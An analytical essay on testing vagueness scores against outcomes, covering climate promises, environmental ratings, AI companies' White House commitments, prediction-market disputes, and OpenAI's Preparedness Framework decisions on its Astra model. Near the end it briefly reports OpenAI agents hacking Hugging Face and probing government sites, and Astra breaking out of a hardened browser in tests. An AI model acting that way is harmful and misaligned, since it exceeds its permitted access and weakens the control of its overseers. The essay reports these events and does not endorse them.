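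Random selection is not enough, because auditors must also be equally good at finding violations at companies with vague disclosures and at companies with specific ones. When the violation is a broken promise, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a vague promise was broken. Audits are also expensive, and small samples give weak evidence. Even if auditors caught every violation, auditing 100 companies of each kind in the invented example would reveal 10 violations against 20, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

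A third approach uses *shocks that raise detection*. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and the press, investors and regulators suddenly took a close interest in their accounts. If these companies had been committing fraud at the same rate as everyone else, any excess of discovered fraud among them must have come from the extra scrutiny. The usual detection rate is then

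$$\text{usual detection rate} = \frac{\text{recorded rate in normal times}}{\text{recorded rate under scrutiny}}$$

The method assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it missed some, the true violation rate is higher and the usual detection rate lower than the formula suggests. The method also fails if Andersen's clients committed fraud more often than other companies, because more frauds would then have been found among them even without the extra scrutiny.

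To validate a vagueness score, a researcher could make this calculation separately for vague and specific companies. In the invented example, complete scrutiny would reveal 20 violations among the vague companies instead of 6, and 10 among the specific ones instead of 8, so the detection rates are 30 and 80 percent. With real data, it would be hard to find enough vague and specific companies that experienced the same shock, and to be sure that the extra scrutiny exposed the same share of violations in both groups.

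A researcher who can't use any of these methods can at least report how uneven detection would have to be to reverse the result. In the example, the record shows 6 violations among vague companies and 8 among specific ones. If violations at vague companies are detected less than three-quarters as often as those at specific companies, the vague companies are really the worse group. Readers can then judge whether a gap of that size is plausible.

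## Comparing companies' promises with their measured conduct

Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, so studies of corporate promises are a closer model for testing them than studies of risk sections. Researchers who study promises score each one when the company makes it and later measure what the company did, ideally using a source the company doesn't control.

Climate researchers have measured companies' conduct in two ways. One is to check whether a company kept its promise. That works for a promise to cut emissions by 25 percent between 2015 and 2020, but not for a promise to "work toward a smaller footprint", which hardly any conduct would break. This method therefore leaves out the vaguest text, as happens with risks too vague to check. The other way is to measure all companies on the same scale, such as tons of carbon dioxide, whatever they promised. This provides an outcome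 even for companies that made vague promises.

### Vague climate promises and emissions

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, built a vagueness score for climate promises. They used ClimateBERT, a language model with extra training on about two million paragraphs of news, research abstracts and company reports. It finds the commitments in a company's climate-related text and classifies each one as specific or not, where specific means roughly that it contains something quantifiable. The cheap-talk index for company $i$ in year $t$ is the share that are not specific:

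$$\text{CTI}_{i,t} = \frac{\text{non-specific commitments}_{i,t}}{\text{all commitments}_{i,t}}$$

A report with 20 commitments, 11 of them non-specific, scores 0.55. The index ignores how many promises a company makes, so a company with a single vague one scores 1. In *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) apply the index to large European companies and explain that the denominator includes sentences about actions as well as commitments. A company can therefore lower its score by describing in detail what it has already done, without promising anything.

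Bingler and colleagues scored 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World index, which covers larger companies in developed countries. In a blog post about the study, they report that climate commitments grew by nearly 20 percent over the period and cheap talk by almost 80 percent.

They then compared the index with two outcomes. The first was the growth in a company's greenhouse gas emissions:

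$$\Delta\text{GHG}_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{CTI}_{i,t} + \eta_{c} + \delta_{s,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\eta_c$ gives each country its own baseline and $\delta_{s,t}$ does the same for each sector in each year. The second outcome was bad environmental news in the following year, which Bingler and colleagues took from the data firm RepRisk and weighted by severity, novelty and reach. The coefficients below come from slides they presented before the article appeared. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations and Scope 2 from the energy it buys. The total also includes Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers.

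| Outcome | Years | Coefficient on the index | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in Scope 1 and 2, same year | 2010–2020 | −0.098 | 0.38 |
| Growth in total emissions, same year | 2010–2020 | −0.017 | 0.86 |
| Growth in Scope 1 and 2, same year | 2017–2020 | 0.073 or 0.135 | 0.28 or 0.01 |
| Growth in total emissions, same year | 2017–2020 | 0.320 or 0.323 | below 0.001 |
| Bad news, following year | 2010–2020 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
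| Bad news, following year | 2017–2020 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

(Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the regression.)

If emissions growth is a proportion, a coefficient of 0.32 means that a company with an index 0.1 higher had emissions growth about 3 percentage points higher. That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the *p*-value. There was no relationship over the full eleven years, so the result depends on the choice of period. It is also strongest for total emissions, which include Scope 3, the part that is hardest to measure and that companies control least. The equation has no term for a company's own growth, and a fast-growing company may both emit more and write more loosely about its plans.

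The emissions test also doesn't show that the index predicts anything, because the index and the emissions are from the same year. The news test is better because it uses the previous year's index. But the slides also report that companies with more bad news had a higher index in the same year, which Bingler and colleagues interpret as companies trying to repair their reputations. Since scandals can continue for years, some of the apparent prediction may come from scandals that began before the index was measured.

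Other studies have found more encouraging results. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) examines investor calls at 4,921 companies and finds that managers who talked about climate more than their company's characteristics would suggest later cut carbon dioxide emissions. *An empirical analysis of the climate ‘talk–walk’ hypothesis* (Coen, Herman and Pegram, 2022) compares 725 sustainability reports with ten years of emissions and finds mixed results, depending on the type of talk. These findings are compatible with the cheap-talk result, because a manager can talk about climate a lot and still be specific.

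The index also responds to factors largely unrelated to sincerity. Bax and colleagues found that the median for EURO STOXX 50 companies rose from 0.550 to 0.592 after an EU directive made sustainability reporting mandatory. They suggest that a high index may reflect legal caution or templates rather than deliberate misrepresentation. They had only one year of reports under the new rules and no comparison group, so the directive may not be the cause. Either way, researchers should adjust for the year, as with 10-Ks.

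### Targets that companies met, missed or dropped

The most direct evidence on whether companies keep their promises comes from Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*. They studied emissions targets due in 2020, using a company survey run by CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. Their sample was the 1,041 companies whose targets ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of their Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions.

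A target counted as achieved if the company reported full progress or marked it as achieved. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in the 2021 survey and had fallen short. It counted as having disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without having met it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
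| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

More than three times as many companies dropped a target as admitted missing one, and the table probably understates how often companies drop targets. Jiang and colleagues classified a company as having achieved its targets if it met at least one and failed none, so a company that met one target and dropped another was still counted as having achieved its targets. They also left out companies that had stopped answering the survey altogether.

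The success rate depends heavily on how a researcher counts dropped targets. Leaving them out gives 633 successes among 721 companies, or 88 percent, while counting them all as failures gives 61 percent. Neither figure is right, because some of the companies that dropped a target would have met it and others would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues could check this where the target was an absolute amount and the company still disclosed its emissions, and they found that 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed. If that rate held for all 320 companies that dropped a target, the true success rate would be about 72 percent.

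Dropped promises therefore need their own outcome category. Some companies seem to have quietly removed targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones. It can be hard to tell which happened, as with the Finnish airline Finnair. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), by 2020 Finnair's target for that year was missing from its financial statements, and the airline had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The new targets were more ambitious, but they also gave Finnair more time before anyone could say it had failed.

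Only 15 percent of these companies dropped their targets in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the dropped targets. Companies that dropped a target had more often been behind schedule in earlier years than companies that achieved one. Jiang and colleagues classified companies as leaders or laggards by whether their recent emissions cuts were above or below the median for their industry. For a vagueness test, it would also help to record what replaced each dropped target, because replacing a number with an aspiration is different from replacing it with a bigger number.

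A test based only on admitted failures would also be distorted because some groups of companies drop their targets more often than others. Only two energy companies had a failed target, but about 39 percent had dropped theirs, the highest share of any sector. In countries that require environmental disclosure, 34 percent of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when companies are under more pressure, dropping a target may be less damaging than missing it.

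Developers can drop promises from their safety frameworks in the same way, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitment to pause. A researcher who checked only the current version of a framework would miss any dropped promises.

### What happened to companies that missed

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies with failed targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so explicitly, with words such as "failed" or "missed". The media reported failures at three of the 88 companies, all of which had admitted the failure themselves. A researcher who relied on news coverage to label outcomes would therefore have identified about 3 percent of the companies that missed their targets.

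Announcing a target improved a company's media sentiment and environmental ratings, but missing one had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental shareholder proposals. The exceptions were two of the companies in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. Their shares fell by 5.8 and 4.2 percent more than expected from one day before to ten days after the articles about them, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worry that stakeholders end up punishing companies that are honest about failing.

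All of these targets had a number and a date, so specificity alone did not make companies accountable. The study can't show whether vaguer promises do worse, because it included none. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, which makes overpromising a less plausible explanation for the failures.

Share prices would be a poor substitute for measured conduct here. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, a follow-up study of 2,417 announcements, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) found that share prices tended to fall when a company announced a target. They fell more when the company's disclosure was more credible, and the companies whose prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors may have expected the credible promises to cost money. A researcher who took a rising share price as a sign of a good promise would therefore tend to give lower scores to the companies that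 later cut their emissions more.

### Testing ratings against pollution records

The outcomes in the emissions-target study come from the companies' own survey answers. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) compares environmental ratings with a more independent record, data from US regulators. The ratings came from KLD, whose scores were then the most widely used in academic research. KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks for seven environmental "strengths", such as a strong pollution prevention program, and seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions.

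The working-paper version by Chatterji and colleagues covers 588 companies and 3,831 company-years from 1991 to 2003. They measured conduct by toxic chemicals reported to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), fines for breaking environmental laws, major spills, and cases in which regulators denied a permit or shut down an offshore facility. They controlled for size, industry and year, then repeated each test, also controlling for the company's past record on the same outcome. The table shows what was associated with one additional concern.

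| Outcome | Without past record | With past record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Fines per year (average 1.06) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The fines and spills came two years after the rating. The toxic emissions data were from the same year as the rating, but the EPA published them two years later, so KLD could not have seen them. These associations were all statistically significant, but the total number of strengths predicted none of the outcomes. KLD assigns concerns mostly for what a company has already done wrong, and strengths for programs, plans and products, which are closer to promises. Companies with the mark for beneficial products had higher toxic emissions and more fines than others of similar size in their industry. Chatterji and colleagues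 point out that they measured only harms, so the strengths might still predict benefits, such as new green products.

Even the concerns added little to what past emissions already predicted. A model that used past emissions, size, industry and year had an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.831, meaning that it explained about 83 percent of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 ratings raised this to 0.832. With the ratings but without past emissions, it was 0.745. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, KLD had flagged only 53 percent for substantial emissions.

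A company that has repeatedly broken its promises will probably break another, and a reader can predict that without scoring any text. A test of a vagueness score should therefore measure how much the score improves on predictions from past conduct, as well as whether it predicts later conduct. The emissions regression for the cheap-talk index does not control for past conduct.

### AI companies and their promises to the White House

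Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this general kind on AI companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety.

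The text doesn't specify how to tell whether a company has complied, so Wang and colleagues turned it into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's published documents up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

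The average score was 53 percent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Most of the others scored between 37 and 53 percent, and Apple, which had signed only months before the cutoff, scored 13 percent. The commitment with the lowest average score was the security of model weights, at 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

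A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence from the company itself that it had kept its promise, since they excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They acknowledge that a company may have kept its promise without publishing anything, sometimes for good reason, because describing how it protects model weights could help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence.

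This makes the scores a risky measure of outcomes when testing whether vague safety frameworks predict broken promises. Suppose two developers each keep 20 of the 30 promises, but one documents 18 of them and the other documents 8, so they score 60 and 27 percent. If the second developer also writes a vaguer framework, because it publishes little detail about anything, a researcher would wrongly conclude that vagueness predicted broken promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. That gap may reflect better conduct by the members, more disclosure, or both.

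Some commitments were too vague to judge confidently. In one, the companies promised to strengthen their trust and safety teams, support safety research, improve privacy and protect children, and Wang and colleagues ask what would count as enough. They gave credit for constructive steps, even if a company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

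Under a lenient rule like this, vague promises tend to look kept, because almost any relevant activity satisfies them. A stricter rule tends to make them look broken. For trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues required evidence that the team had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection earned the point. In both cases the scorers had to supply a standard that the promise lacked. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if each had given a 1 at random 53 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement.

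Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies scored 100 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either.

The study could not have tested a vagueness score across companies, because the companies signed largely the same text. The wording varies much more between commitments, so a researcher could test whether companies kept the vague ones less often than the specific ones. But the result would depend on how leniently the scorers had treated the vague ones. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.

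### Who produces the record of conduct

The studies in this section differ most in where their conduct data come from.

| Record | Who produces it | If the company keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental fines and permit denials | Regulators | The record still exists |
| Toxic emissions from US factories | The company, under a legal duty | The company risks a penalty |
| Progress on emissions targets | The company, voluntarily | The target "disappears" |
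| Bad environmental news | Journalists and campaigners | The record exists if somebody noticed |
| Compliance with the White House commitments | The company, mostly voluntarily | The company scores zero |

None of these records is perfect. Regulators only fine the violations they find, and factories can misreport what they release. *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* warns that a company's carbon figures can also change for reasons unrelated to cleaner production, such as selling part of the business or changing the calculation method, and notes that there is no standard reporting framework. But emissions are physical quantities that a regulator can monitor and an outsider can estimate. Jiang and colleagues needed companies' continued emissions disclosures to work out that most of the absolute targets those companies had dropped would have failed.

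Most AI safety promises can't be checked against a measured quantity, as climate promises can be checked against tons of carbon dioxide. Outsiders can easily check promises to publish something, which account for seven of the 30 White House indicators, because publishing is the promised conduct. They can also see whether a company offers a reward for reporting flaws in its models, but not whether it watches for employees who might steal model weights. Only Anthropic's documents indicated that it had a program for this. To check whether the other 15 companies had one, a researcher would need an inspection, a leak or testimony from someone inside.

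## Later disputes over meaning as a test of vagueness scores

If a text is vague, its readers should disagree about what it requires. Later disagreement is therefore a more direct test of a vagueness score than emissions, fines or restatements, since a company can write vaguely and still behave well. A rule that every reader applies the same way probably isn't vague. Researchers can look for disputes that people raised on their own, or they can ask readers to apply a text to some cases and see whether they agree.

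### Disputed prediction-market contracts

Prediction markets produce many recorded disputes. On a site such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and each contract has written rules for deciding whether it did. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) describe how an outcome is settled. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it becomes final. A challenge can send the question to a vote among holders of a digital token.

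One contract, which drew over $200 million in trading, was a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The result of the vote was "No", which angered many of them.

Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, tested whether unclear rules lead to disputes like this one. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, they listed ten ways a contract's rules can be unclear. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each contract from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on all ten. When a contract allowed several ways of settling the question, the model had to grade the weakest one, because earlier versions of the prompt had produced scores that were too lenient for contracts that relied on "a census of credible reporting".

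The sample contained 10,000 sets of rules from Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. Disputes are rare, so Hall and Paschal included more disputed contracts than a random sample would contain. Their main analysis covers Polymarket, where disputes are easier to identify.

Of several statistical methods tried for predicting disputes from the ten scores, the best had an AUC of about 0.75 on contracts it had not been fitted to. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the method was chosen for its results on those same contracts. The strongest predictors were vague wording of the question, doubt about which person or thing counts, and the lack of a named source to settle the question.

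Hall and Paschal also sorted the contracts into grades, and those with the worst grade were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those with the best. Oversampling disputed contracts should not affect the AUC much, but it can shrink a ratio like this. Suppose 20 percent of the best-graded contracts in a sample had disputes and 68 percent of the worst-graded did, a ratio of 3.4. If the researchers had included disputed contracts at 100 times the rate of the others, the rates among all contracts would be about 0.25 and 2.1 percent, a ratio of more than 8.

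Two of their own caveats are more serious. GPT-4.1's training data may have shown which contracts ended in disputes, so they plan to repeat the test on contracts that haven't been settled yet. Some events may also be hard to judge however well the rules are written. Those events would produce both unclear rules and disputes, even if better drafting would have prevented none of the disputes.

### Money, topics and facts

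Traders also have more reason to dispute a contract when more money depends on it. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a known dispute history. Traders had disputed 1,634 of them (0.31 percent), but those contracts accounted for 8.6 percent of the trading, so the average disputed contract had about 28 times as much trading as the average contract. The disputes themselves may have caused some of that trading.

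Hall and Paschal's model used only the ten clarity scores and did not adjust for the amount of money at stake, which could bias the result in either direction. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that contracts with more specific rules attracted more trading. Of the contracts with their lowest specificity score, 51 percent reached $1,000 in trading, compared with 83 percent of those with a score of 3. If clear contracts have more money at stake, leaving it out of the model will understate the effect of vagueness. But popular subjects such as politicians' public remarks may be both heavily traded and hard to write rules for, which would overstate the effect.

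Mahrous and Di Pietro predicted which contracts would be disputed, with an AUC of 0.78, but they used each contract's topic and listing date as well as its wording. Reviewing the 5 percent of contracts rated riskiest would have caught 27 percent of the disputes, but about 98 percent of those reviewed would have been false alarms.

Mahrous and Di Pietro got better evidence about wording by comparing each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause for unusual circumstances, such as a postponed match, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute as those without one. Among the contracts with such clauses, however, those that covered more circumstances had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro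 suggest that people add these clauses when they expect trouble. A score that simply rewarded detail would therefore favor some of the contracts most likely to be disputed.

In a separate analysis, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those settled by an automatic data feed. This fits one of the main predictors that Hall and Paschal found, although neither study controlled for the amount of money at stake.

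Some disputes probably have little to do with meaning. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price rose or fell in a given 15 minutes leave little room for interpretation, yet traders disputed 0.40 percent of them, slightly more than average. To validate a vagueness score, a researcher should read a sample of the disputes and separate arguments about the rules from arguments about the facts.

Wen and colleagues got a much weaker result using only the contracts' wording. They gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed contracts, along with a dozen examples, and asked which contracts would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that disputes mostly come from outside developments, such as conflicting news reports.

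That conclusion seems too strong. GPT-4o, the worst of the four models, was right only 40 percent of the time, which is too far below half to be chance on 1,098 contracts. Reversing all its answers would have made it right 60 percent of the time, better than any of the others. So the rules contained some information about disputes, but the models used it incorrectly. Hall and Paschal avoided this problem by learning from past disputes how much each kind of unclarity mattered. Their AUC of 0.75 corresponds to about 68 percent accuracy on a balanced sample if scores follow bell curves of equal width, so the gap between the two studies is real but moderate.

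### Disagreement between courts

Court rulings also record disagreement over meaning, providing evidence from outside prediction markets and from professional readers. *The Economic Costs of Ambiguous Laws* (Giommoni, Guiso and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the full body of Italian legislation and found that lower courts and the Supreme Court of Cassation disagreed more often in cases involving poorly written laws. The disagreement rate also varied systematically from court to court, so it depends on the readers as well as the text.

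Both records depend on somebody having a reason to object. A case normally reaches a supreme court only if one side thinks an appeal is worth the cost. Polymarket traders have money at stake, can usually observe the event, and have a formal way to object, yet they dispute only about one in 320 contracts. Few company promises meet those conditions. Outsiders can argue about whether a company took "appropriate" precautions only if they know which precautions it took. Sometimes enough is public for such an argument, as with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But a lack of disputes is weak evidence that a company's promises are clear.

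### Asking readers to apply the text

Researchers don't have to wait for a dispute. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give raters a policy and a set of cases, and ask whether the policy permits each case. Their measure, called DELTA, is the average disagreement:

$$\text{DELTA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}4p_j(1-p_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases and $p_j$ is the share of raters who judge that the policy permits case $j$. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool conflict with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$, which is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

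Suppose ten raters judge two cases. Nine think the policy permits the first, so it scores $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.36$. It would score the same if nine thought the policy prohibited it. The raters split five to five on the second, so it scores $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$, the maximum. A single dissenter in ten is therefore enough to give a case more than a third of the maximum score. The policy's DELTA score is the average of the two cases, 0.68.

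Each rater answers two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers no to both counts as half a vote for "permits". If every rater answered no to both, the case would score 1 despite their agreement, because they would be agreeing that the policy doesn't settle the matter.

Dong and colleagues tried this with 20 university speech policies they had written, ranging from a ban on true threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real campus controversies. Thirty US adults, evenly divided among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The researchers then had a language model play 30 stakeholders and answer the same questions.

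The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48. That is moderate at best, and with only 20 policies on one subject, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75. Scores based on the text alone did worse. A dictionary measure of how concrete the words were had almost no relationship with human disagreement. When language models rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, the relationship was weak, and it remained weak when they were asked to imagine how people with different views would apply the policy.

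The human answers can be used to validate a vagueness score, and the simulated ones are a cheap but uncertain substitute. However, the people who gave the human answers had nothing at stake, and the researchers had told them to apply the policy like a referee. Dong and colleagues leave to future research whether DELTA predicts real conflicts over a policy. The scores also depend on the chosen cases and raters, so they can only rank policies that the same kinds of raters have judged on the same cases.

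### Texts that sound decisive

Readers can disagree about what a rule means even when it sounds precise. For example, a rule might require new commercial buildings to be "net-zero" from the day they are completed. A developer may think buying carbon offsets is enough, while an environmental campaigner thinks it isn't, and neither is misreading the rule.

Dong and colleagues built a test of this problem from Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. They wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that two groups of simulated raters should apply in the same way. They wrote another ten that sounded concrete but depended on a term the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous. The order from direct ratings, averaged over three language models, was nearly the reverse of DELTA's.

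DELTA's success here means little, because the researchers designed the policies, cases and raters together to produce this pattern. They also acknowledge that someone could design texts to defeat DELTA. The failure of the direct ratings is more informative, because it shows that a model asked how ambiguous a text is can respond to the tone and miss a disagreement about what the text requires. A company could improve such a rating by writing more firmly, without resolving that disagreement.

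### Promises that nothing can contradict

Another possible outcome is a contradiction between what a company promises and what it does. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for contradictions within privacy policies by pairing each promise with descriptions of the company's practices elsewhere in the same policy. A panel of three language models voted on the pairs that passed several automatic filters and confirmed at least one contradiction at 15 of 123 companies whose policies dated from 2026.

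Hedged promises hardly ever count as contradicted under this method. If a policy says "we do not sell your personal information" and later describes giving identifiers to advertising partners, the panel can call that a contradiction, but a policy that says "we may share data with partners" has allowed for the same practice. Brackin instructed the models not to count pairs of the second kind, which is reasonable, since the company has done what it said it might do. But a company could then remove a contradiction by changing "do not" to "may", without changing its conduct.

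A researcher who tested a vagueness score against these contradictions could therefore find that vaguer companies contradict themselves less. That result would follow from the definition of a contradiction and would not be evidence of how the companies behave.

It is less clear whether companies escape contradictions by promising little. Airbnb's policy yielded only three commitments, about ten descriptions of practices per commitment, and no confirmed contradictions. But Uber had a higher ratio of descriptions to commitments, 18 to 1, and three confirmed contradictions. Across all 123 companies, the ratio was not significantly related to contradictions. The panel's accuracy is also unknown, since no independent experts have checked its verdicts, and Brackin has a commercial interest in privacy-policy analysis. In an earlier pilot, a human reviewer judged 45 of 71 flagged pairs to be genuine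 contradictions, while the models dismissed 57 of the 71.

Hedging is also a problem for tests based on disagreement. Here are three invented promises from a company that shares data with advertisers.

| Promise | Does sharing contradict it? | Would readers disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| "We never share your data" | Yes | Hardly |
| "We share your data only where appropriate" | Depends on the reader | Yes |
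| "We may share your data" | No | Hardly |

The third promise leaves open what the company will do, so it should get a high vagueness score. But it clearly permits sharing, so it would get a low DELTA score and probably cause no dispute. Disagreement can validate the part of a vagueness score that detects unclear standards, such as "appropriate", but not the part that detects discretion, such as "may".

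A clear rule can be weak. One of the university policies bans physical violence and states that expression alone doesn't violate it. Readers should find this policy easy to apply to most speech because it permits nearly all speech. A company could likewise reduce disagreement about its promises by promising less.

The answers collected for DELTA can help detect promises that are clear but rule out almost nothing. A policy that permits every case and one that prohibits every case both score 0, but the average of $p_j$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the cases describe conduct that a promise ought to rule out, a low DELTA score with an average near 1 indicates such a promise.

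## AI threshold determinations and pauses as outcome data

An AI developer's safety framework commits it to act when one of its models becomes dangerous enough, so an obvious test of the framework is what the developer does when that happens. Threshold determinations and pauses could both serve as outcome labels. In a threshold determination, the developer decides that a model has reached, has not reached, or may have reached a capability level named in its framework. A pause is a halt or delay in training or releasing a model. The developer that wrote the framework also makes both decisions.

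### How a developer makes a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical level. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. They choose in advance which result on each test would suggest the model has reached one of these levels, but the framework doesn't state those results.

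The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a high test result alone doesn't establish that the model has crossed a threshold.

The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the committee's members, and can act without consulting them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

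OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. The safeguards must, in OpenAI's own judgment, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Turtel and colleagues also took their labels from the firms being tested, but auditors had checked some of the figures. OpenAI's framework does not require an outsider to check a determination.

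### OpenAI's Astra model

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown software flaws and, without human help, build working "exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says this threshold "sounds extremely high".

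If a model reaches it, the framework's instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as "required by the company's preparedness framework".

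Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on how one reads it. "Cannot rule out" is not one of the conclusions the framework lists for the committee, so the duty to halt may not have applied yet. If it did apply, a strict reading would require OpenAI to stop all development of Astra, while a lenient one would require a halt only until OpenAI had *specified* adequate safeguards, and the company listed new ones in the same announcement. The framework also requires safeguards that work during development, but again OpenAI judges whether they do.

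OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

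The two-week pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It did not result from the Astra determination. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WGAU, dates the pause to July. OpenAI had not announced any Critical determination at that point.

OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that most of the document dated from 2023, when these dangers were still hypothetical. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. When it announced the rewrite, it had been unable to rule out that level for eleven days. A researcher testing a vagueness score should score the version in force on August 7, because what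 happened with Astra will influence the wording of the next one.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. This time OpenAI published some of its evidence. In one test, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organizations on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

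### What outside experts said in July

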